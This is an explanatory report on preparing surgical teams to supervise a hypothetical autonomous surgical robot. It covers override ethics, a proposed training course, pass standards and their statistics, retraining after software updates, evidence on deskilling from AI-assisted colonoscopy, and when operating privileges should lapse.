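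In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over a well-tested, accurate AI, while 8.4% agreed that the AI's should. About 30% agreed that the patient should choose. A patient under anaesthetic can't choose, which is another reason to explain before the operation that the surgeon may override the robot. But the preference for human judgement has its own bias. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, cardiologists said they would trust an AI system if it confirmed what they already thought.

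Much of the disagreement goes away if the class separates stopping the robot from doing something else instead. A 9% chance that the robot is about to clip the main bile duct is enough to justify stopping it, because that injury is much worse than a delay. Even unease is a good reason to pause a robot before an irreversible step. Berz argues that mere unease does not justify departing from a validated diagnostic tool, which may be right when a doctor has hours to decide. However, a surgeon who stopped the robot and then clipped a different structure, relying on the same glance at the screen, would be wrong about nine times in ten. Before acting on their own view, the surgeon should expose more of the anatomy, take an X-ray of the ducts or ask a colleague.

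### Refusing to use a function without training

*An update allows the robot to clip and cut by itself. The surgeon has trained only on the manual version, and the next course is in two months. A manager asks the surgeon to use the new function tomorrow.*

A surgeon who has not been trained to use the robot's autonomous function may refuse to use it, and probably must. The surgeon can still treat the patient by operating the same robot by hand. Using the function without training would expose the patient to a risk that comes more from the hospital's timetable than from the patient's illness. One of the nurses whom İnam and colleagues interviewed about a proposed autonomous robot also wanted staff to be adequately trained before anyone used it on patients.

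Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that surgeons could need certification for each AI tool, which would give them a simple fact to disclose to patients. They argue that concealing a lack of certification could breach informed consent even if the surgeon operated competently.

The answer is less obvious if the autonomous function is much safer than the surgeon operating by hand, or if the patient cannot wait and nobody else can operate. The surgeon might then reasonably use it, after telling the patient about the missing training. A surgeon also can't refuse indefinitely. If the robot proves better for patients, a surgeon who avoids the course is failing to keep up, so a surgeon who refuses to use the robot should ask for a place on the course the same day. If the hospital treats refusal as a right, it can't then give the surgeon's operating list to someone who doesn't refuse.

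### When a nurse sees the error

*The scrub nurse thinks the clip applier is closing around too much tissue. The surgeon is looking at the same picture and says nothing.*

The nurse should say "stop". The surgeon's silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because people can look directly at an error without noticing it. The patient can't object, and a pause takes a few seconds. In the UK, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's code also requires nurses to act without delay if they believe a patient is at risk.

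The best objection to having scrub nurses call "stop" is that they are not trained to identify bile ducts, and a surgeon who hears it five times per operation will begin to ignore it. This supports teaching nurses what a misplaced clip looks like, but it is a poor reason for a nurse who believes something is wrong to stay quiet. Hospitals often teach staff to raise a concern twice before taking it to someone more senior, but there may be time for only one word when a clip is about to close.

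Pressing the emergency stop is riskier than speaking up, because it can weaken the robot's grip on a bleeding vessel. The nurse should press it if the arm keeps moving dangerously and the surgeon doesn't react.

A duty to speak up is fair only if speaking up is safe. If a surgeon humiliates a nurse over a false alarm, the next nurse will wait to be certain. A hospital that disciplined a nurse for missing a problem the surgeon also missed would be shifting the blame for the robot's failure from the surgeon to someone with less authority.

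### Telling the patient afterwards

*The robot clips the main bile duct. The surgeon notices, stops it and removes the clip. The duct looks undamaged, and the patient wakes up well.*

If the robot had cut the duct, few people would defend keeping it from the patient. British guidance tells doctors and nurses to inform the patient when something has gone wrong and caused harm, apologise, offer a remedy if possible and explain the likely effects. It gives them more discretion over near misses.

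In this case, the patient needs to know for a medical reason. A clip can cause an injury that appears only later, as the duct narrows, and a patient who knows this will seek help sooner if their skin turns yellow. If the surgeon had stopped the robot before it touched the duct, the patient could do little with the information and might worry for nothing. Still, the patient agreed to let a robot operate, so briefly telling them how that went seems a small courtesy. The surgeon should report the event to the hospital either way.

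When a robot clips the wrong duct and the surgeon doesn't stop it in time, an honest account to the patient includes both the robot's error and the surgeon's slow response. Saying only "The robot malfunctioned" or "I clipped the wrong duct" leaves out one of them. The surgeon could say, "The robot put a clip on the wrong duct. I was watching, and I didn't notice until it had closed. I'm sorry. We don't yet know why it happened, and I'll tell you when we do." Some patients will first need a reminder that the surgeon used a robot.

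### Whether teaching changes what people do

Discussing these cases should help staff explain what they ought to do, but it may not make them do it. In a randomised trial published in 2016, practising anaesthetists who had taken a workshop on speaking up challenged their colleagues in a simulated operation no more than those who had not yet taken it. The trial involved neither robots nor nurses, but its result fits with the life-support experiment, in which a warning that the aid could fail helped much less than practising with failures.

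Practice may also be a better way to teach people to speak up. In a drill, the instructor could ask the surgeon to dismiss the nurse's first "stop", then check whether the nurse repeats it.

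## Building the course and setting the pass standard

No ready-made course teaches surgeons to supervise a robot that can clip and cut by itself, and courses for level 0 robots are a weak model. Walshaw, Fadel and colleagues (2025), in *Essential components and validation of multi-specialty robotic surgical training curricula*, reviewed 66 studies of such courses, 52 of them from a single centre. The courses ranged from under six hours to five years. No study fully assessed what participants thought of the course, what they learned, how they worked afterwards and whether the results lasted.

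### An example course

The course in this table is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. It is designed for one hospital with a da Vinci Xi and a hypothetical level 2 function that clips and cuts during gallbladder removal. Thirty people attend in six teams, each with a console surgeon, a bedside assistant, a scrub nurse, a circulating nurse and an anaesthetist.

| Module | Who attends | What they do | Evidence |
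|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Online preparation | Everyone, 2 hours | Learn the robot's tasks, weaknesses and stop controls, and their legal duties, then pass a test | Trial of suturing with a level 0 robot; the legal content is a proposal |
| 2. Recognition | Surgeon and assistant, 4 hours; scrub nurse, first 2 hours | Predict the next move in paused videos, then supervise a simulated robot that sometimes goes wrong | Student experiments in keyhole surgery and process control |
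| 3. Takeover | Surgeon and assistant, 3 hours | Stop the robot halfway through a clip, match the hand controls and finish by hand | Procedures for level 0 robots; no trial |
| 4. Undocking and conversion | Whole team, 3 hours | Remove the robot during bleeding, a cardiac arrest and a jammed instrument | Drills with level 0 robots, mostly without a control group |
| 5. Mixed drills | Whole team, 3 hours | Respond to failures without knowing which will occur | Experiment with airline pilots |
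| 6. Test | Surgeon, 3 hours; others, 1 hour | The surgeon supervises 40 short runs, then the team does one drill | Proposal |

A surgeon would spend 18 hours on the course, an assistant 16, a scrub nurse 11, and the circulating nurse and anaesthetist 9 each. Training six teams would take 378 staff hours. People move on when they reach the standard, so some will need longer.

Nurses need the team modules as much as surgeons do. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, 7 of 25 nursing staff at a Brazilian hospital had faced an emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures and unstable systems. Undocking comes before the mixed drills because a team must be able to remove the robot to finish them. The modules could run over a month, with the test a week after the last drill.

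Module 5 has four drills of 45 minutes each, including the debriefing. Three use the failures chosen earlier (the wrong tube, the early cut and the frozen picture), and in the fourth nothing goes wrong. Each team does the drills in a different order. In the wrong-tube drill, the surgeon deliberately dismisses the scrub nurse's first "stop". After the frozen picture, the team also has to photograph the screens and phone the other operating rooms.

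The main equipment is a second console, from which a hidden surgeon can act as the autonomous robot. The hospital also needs pig livers with the gallbladder attached, a mannequin, release tools, open and keyhole instruments, and cameras with synchronised clocks. The hands-on sessions would occupy the robot for about 84 hours, or ten to eleven working days, which is a lot for a hospital with only one. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, an Italian survey of 735 trainees and young specialists, the median centre had one robot, 54% of respondents had no double console, and 42% had no usable simulation software. A hospital with so little equipment might have to share a training centre for modules 2 and 3, but should still run the team drills in its own operating room.

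A surgeon, a nurse educator, an anaesthetist and a clinical engineer could share the teaching. Two other people should score the test, because instructors may be lenient with people they have taught. For the bedside work, these examiners could start from the performance measures in *Patient‐side performance metrics and errors in robotic surgery* (Würnschimmel, Boese and colleagues, 2026).

### Who should run the course

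| Provider | Advantages | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Knows the software and has reports of failures from many hospitals | Sells more robots if training is short and the robot looks safe |
| Hospital | Can train real teams in their own operating room | Loses operating time to training, and may lower the standard to keep a surgeon working |
| Professional society | Can set one standard for many hospitals and different makes of robot | May depend on manufacturers' sponsorship or on income from its own courses |

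Walshaw and colleagues write that current training often relies on industry-led courses and independent fellowships, without validated accreditation. Some hospital courses also involve manufacturers. *Simulation-based robotic surgery training boosts team confidence, communication* (Moura, 2025) describes a programme at Duke University Hospital, where a nurse manager had found no standard curriculum for operating-room nurses and technologists. The programme covers troubleshooting and emergency undocking, and new staff have a training day with vendor partners. Staff confidence approached 100% afterwards, but confidence is poor evidence of skill.

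The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. The manufacturer would supply the technical teaching and a full list of known failures. A professional society would write the test and keep the scenarios secret, and the hospital would run the drills. An assessor from another hospital, who has less to gain from the result, would decide who passes. Some of this is under discussion. The Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026), the agenda for a July meeting, listed vendor-neutral credentialing and competency tracking but set no rules.

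### Training until the learner reaches a standard

In proficiency-based progression, trainers break a task into steps and define the possible errors in each. They measure how experienced people perform and use the results to set a benchmark. Learners then practise with feedback on those same errors, and move on only when they reach the benchmark, however many attempts they need.

*Randomised trial on the economic impact of proficiency‐based progression* (Puliatti, Rodriguez Peñaranda and colleagues, 2026) used results from 47 medical students who learned to sew a join in chicken tissue with a da Vinci, a level 0 robot. All 35 students whose trainers used the defined errors reached the benchmark, compared with 58% of those who learned from experienced surgeons in the traditional way. Students taught with the full method needed 3 hours of hands-on practice on average, compared with 7.75 hours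 for the traditional group.

These results don't establish that the strict rule about moving on caused the difference. A second group had the same online teaching but didn't have to pass a test before practising, and needed only 14% more time. The traditional group also had different trainers and prepared by reading papers. Assessors judged that group against a list of errors its trainers had not used, which would favour the other groups. Several of the researchers work at Orsi Academy, which ran the training. Still, a precise list of errors gives learners something definite to correct, which is a good reason to use one.

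Developing and validating the list, along with the online material, cost €132,377. With 12 trainees, the full method cost €14,139 per trainee, twice as much as traditional training. It became cheaper only above about 25 trainees. For the six surgeons in the example course, a similar development cost would be about €22,000 each. These costs are a strong reason for a society, or several hospitals together, to write the list once.

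### Setting the benchmark

*Development and validation of objective performance metrics for robot-assisted basic surgical skills* describes a benchmark for sewing with a single-port robot. The researchers first excluded anyone who made a critical error, meaning one that would endanger the patient or do irreversible harm in a real operation. They then set a limit of fewer than 10 errors, which matched the third quartile for nine expert surgeons (about three-quarters of them did not exceed this level). To pass, a learner must meet this limit and make no critical errors.

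A hospital could set its undocking limit in a similar way. Suppose eight experienced teams take 62, 65, 70, 74, 78, 83, 90 and 150 seconds to reach the patient. The average is 84 seconds, but the slowest team raised it by more than 9 seconds. A limit at the median, 76 seconds, would fail half the teams. A limit of 90 seconds would pass seven of the eight, and the hospital could find out separately what delayed the other one.

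The pass standard for recognising errors should be based on what the patient needs, which is for the surgeon to stop the robot before it does something irreversible. It should not be based on how experienced surgeons perform. In the experiment with still images, surgeons accepted about 60% of the wrong suggestions, so a benchmark set at their average would pass someone who missed most errors. Nobody has long experience of supervising an autonomous soft-tissue robot either.

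Scores from real operations could eventually help set standards. In *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak*, surgeons with better scores for joining the bile duct to the bowel had fewer bile leaks. But the researchers wrote that the pass mark needed further research, and those surgeons were operating a level 0 robot.

### What to measure

The example test has 40 runs of about two minutes each. The robot goes wrong in 10 of them, and the surgeon doesn't know which. The numbers in the last column are proposals.

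| Outcome | How to measure it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the first moment the error is recognisable until the arms are still | Before any irreversible action, in all 10 runs with a failure |
| Unneeded takeovers | Takeovers in the 30 runs without a failure, counting brief pauses separately | No more than 3 |
| Critical errors | Two assessors score the video separately | None |
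| Correct announcement | The surgeon says the robot has stopped and who has control, and the assistant repeats it | Every takeover |
| Time to undock | From the order to undock until the team can reach the patient | Within the limit for experienced teams on the same robot |

Before they watch any candidate, the assessors need to agree on when the error became recognisable. Puliatti and colleagues trained pairs of assessors on practice videos until their agreement stayed above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Most needed only two or three videos.

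Ryan and colleagues propose four critical errors for undocking drills:

- moving a cart that carries the arm controlling the bleeding
- pulling out an instrument that is still engaged in tissue
- removing the camera before someone has confirmed by other means that the bleeding is under control
- starting to detach the arms before the team has acknowledged the order

A hospital should add errors specific to takeover, such as taking control with the hand control closed while the jaws are open, or letting the robot resume its task. The da Vinci Xi already prevents the first of these.

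Scoring on speed alone would reward some of these errors. A team can undock faster by pulling out an instrument that is still gripping an artery, and a surgeon can get short stopping times by interrupting the robot whenever it moves. Times also depend on the robot, as Hübler and colleagues found with the Hugo and the da Vinci, so each robot needs its own time limit.

A slow time can still be a sign of errors. In the 20 conversion drills described in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, differences in the number of errors accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in time. Time therefore works best as a limit, and teams that meet it should earn no extra credit for being faster.

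### What ten successes in a row prove

A surgeon who stops the robot in all 10 failure runs has done well, but could still miss many real failures. If the surgeon's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a streak only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
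|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

To show that a surgeon misses fewer than one failure in 20, a hospital would need to test the surgeon on 59 failures without a single miss. With three uneventful runs for every failure, the test would take 236 runs, or nearly eight hours of continuous testing. This standard would also fail many excellent surgeons, because someone who misses only one failure in 100 has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59.

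The 10-run test can also pass a weak surgeon or fail a good one. A surgeon who misses one failure in five has an 11% chance of passing, while one who misses one in 20 has a 40% chance of failing. Allowing one retake raises the better surgeon's chance of passing from 60% to 84%, and the weaker surgeon's from 11% to 20%. That seems a fair trade-off, but unlimited retakes would make the test meaningless, since almost anyone would eventually get 10 in a row. Learners can practise until they succeed, but the test should have a fixed number of runs and use scenarios they have not seen before.

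A hospital therefore cannot use a test of this size to certify that an individual surgeon is safe. It can exclude the surgeons who miss failures most often and record what the others did. An entry such as "Stopped 10 of 10 simulated failures on 4 March, software version 3.2" is more accurate than "competent to supervise". The hospital should keep its other safeguards, such as making the robot wait for permission before it cuts, even when every surgeon has passed.

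Pooled results are better evidence about the course than about any one surgeon. If all six surgeons stop all 10 failures, the 60 successes suggest that the group misses fewer than 5% of failures on average, but one of the six could still be missing one in five.

All these figures assume that one drill's result doesn't affect the next and that every drill is equally hard. Real drills don't meet these assumptions, because surgeons learn during the test, get tired and recognise scenarios. Drawing each scenario at random from a large collection helps, because every run then has the same chance of being a hard one, but the result applies only to that collection's mix of failures. If only three of the 10 runs involve a frozen picture and the surgeon passes all three, the surgeon's failure rate for frozen pictures could still be up to 63%. The simulator may also be easier than an operation, where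 the surgeon doesn't expect the robot to fail.

### How often to repeat the training

Nobody appears to have established how quickly surgeons forget how to take over. In the undocking studies, teams still performed well after three to five months, and a small group had kept most of its knowledge after six. The evidence therefore covers gaps of up to about six months, and it comes from level 0 robots.

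In the example hospital, each surgeon would repeat the 40-run test every six months, and each team would do one mixed drill. At three months, the surgeon would supervise one long run with a single failure near the end, because the short runs don't test whether attention lasts. New staff would complete their modules before working with the autonomous function. A surgeon who never missed a failure would reach 60 successes after two and a half years, but by then the early successes would be weak evidence about the surgeon's current skill or the current software.

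After a software update, the robot may no longer behave as surgeons have learned to predict. Before installing an update, the hospital should ask the manufacturer whether it changes how the robot chooses targets, moves, or stops and hands over control. If it changes none of these, a written notice is enough. If it changes targets or movement, surgeons should repeat the 40-run test with scenarios based on the new version. If it changes stopping or the hand-over, surgeons and assistants should repeat module 3, and each team should do another drill. Otherwise, a surgeon who has practised pressing a pedal until it is automatic will press it in an emergency even if the update has changed its function.

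Hospitals can prepare for some updates. The Society of Robotic Surgery's agenda also lists predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes how it intends to change an algorithm. A hospital could ask to see the plan and book training before the update arrives. If an urgent security fix also changes how the robot behaves, the hospital can install it immediately and switch off the autonomous function until the surgeons have retrained.

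### Losing the skills needed to finish by hand

A surgeon who lets the robot place the clips gets less practice at placing them. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in autonomous surgery. The closest evidence comes from AI-assisted colonoscopy, in which the AI marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel lining) while the doctor controls the instrument.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

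This could mean the doctors had come to rely on the AI, but the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, during the second period, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

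In the second period, doctors using AI also found adenomas in fewer examinations, 25.3% compared with 28.4% before they had it. Reliance on AI would not easily explain a fall while they were using it, but a change in patients could explain both falls. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, with no significant change after adjustment. However, some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in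 the last period, and the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

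Together, these studies make a large, rapid loss of detection skill seem unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. Surgeons could also lose more skill than these doctors did. The doctors handled the instrument throughout, whereas a robot that clips and cuts takes over the hand movements as well as some of the looking.

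van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. In the example hospital, surgeons could clip and cut by hand in at least one operation in five, using a rota fixed in advance so that they don't keep only the easy cases for themselves. The one-in-five figure is a judgement, and the hospital should change it if results by hand get worse.

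### Fewer open operations to learn from

Surgeons were losing practice at open surgery long before robots could act by themselves. HospiMedica's *Shift to Minimally Invasive Techniques Impairs Surgeon's Skills* (2016) described a Texas study in which the number of open gallbladder removals per graduating resident fell sharply after keyhole surgery arrived. *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery* (Tokas, Mavridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that urologists worldwide are getting less and less exposure to open surgery. In *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents*, US residents did about as many hysterectomies in 2024 as in 2018, but fewer through an open abdominal incision, though the case logs cannot show why.

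Robots are also replacing conventional keyhole surgery, the other way to finish an operation without the robot. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* covers 14,313 repairs by 137 surgeons. Between 2017 and 2024, the share done with a robot rose from 8.7% to 66.0%, while the open share fell from 63.2% to 29.2% and the keyhole share from 28.1% to less than 5%. In a department with that pattern, a surgeon who has to abandon the robot may have done very few keyhole repairs recently.

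In UroToday's *Is open surgery training necessary in the era of robotics* (2024), a surgeon named Mandel argued that open training isn't necessary for prostate removal. Mandel estimated that only one robotic operation in 200 or 300 converts to open surgery, and doubted that there are enough open cases to train everyone. The doubt about case numbers is hard to answer. *One step forward, two steps back* asks whether training can add robotic surgery without eroding open and laparoscopic surgery, when US general surgery residents already need at least 850 cases.

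But even at Mandel's rate, a hospital doing 300 such operations a year would convert to open surgery about once a year, so it needs someone who can do it. A realistic policy is to keep a smaller group of surgeons in practice by sending them the hospital's open cases, and to have one of them within reach whenever the robot is in use. The other surgeons still need to be able to open the patient and control bleeding until that colleague arrives. They can practise this on animal tissue or cadavers.

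### When operating privileges should lapse

Hospitals grant surgeons operating privileges, which are permission to perform particular procedures. No regulator or professional society appears to have said when privileges to supervise an autonomous robot should lapse. *Evolving robotic surgery training and improving patient safety* contrasts surgery with aviation, where pilots must demonstrate proficiency before they fly passengers.

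The number of operations is a poor basis for renewal. *ROBECS one*, a study of a robotic surgery curriculum, says that training based mainly on case numbers is not enough to ensure that surgeons learn safely. Case numbers are an even weaker basis for judging takeover skills, because a surgeon can supervise 40 operations without ever having to stop the robot.

The example hospital would give separate permission for operating the robot by hand and for using its autonomous function. Permission for the autonomous function would lapse:

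- seven months after the surgeon last passed the test, which allows a month's grace
- when an update changes how the robot chooses targets, moves, stops or hands over control, until the surgeon has completed the retraining
- after three months without supervising the function, until the surgeon passes another 40-run test
- after a critical error in a test, or a real failure that the surgeon did not stop, until someone has reviewed the video and the surgeon has passed a new test

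These intervals are proposals. The last rule should not be used to punish surgeons. If the review finds that the robot acted too fast for anyone to stop it, the surgeon shouldn't have to retake the test, and the hospital should switch the function off for everybody until the manufacturer fixes it.

A surgeon whose training had lapsed would lose only the autonomous function and could still operate by hand, so no patient would lose their place on the list. The assistant and at least one nurse in the room should also have up-to-date training. The booking system should enforce the training dates automatically, so that managers cannot cancel a refresher and keep using the function.
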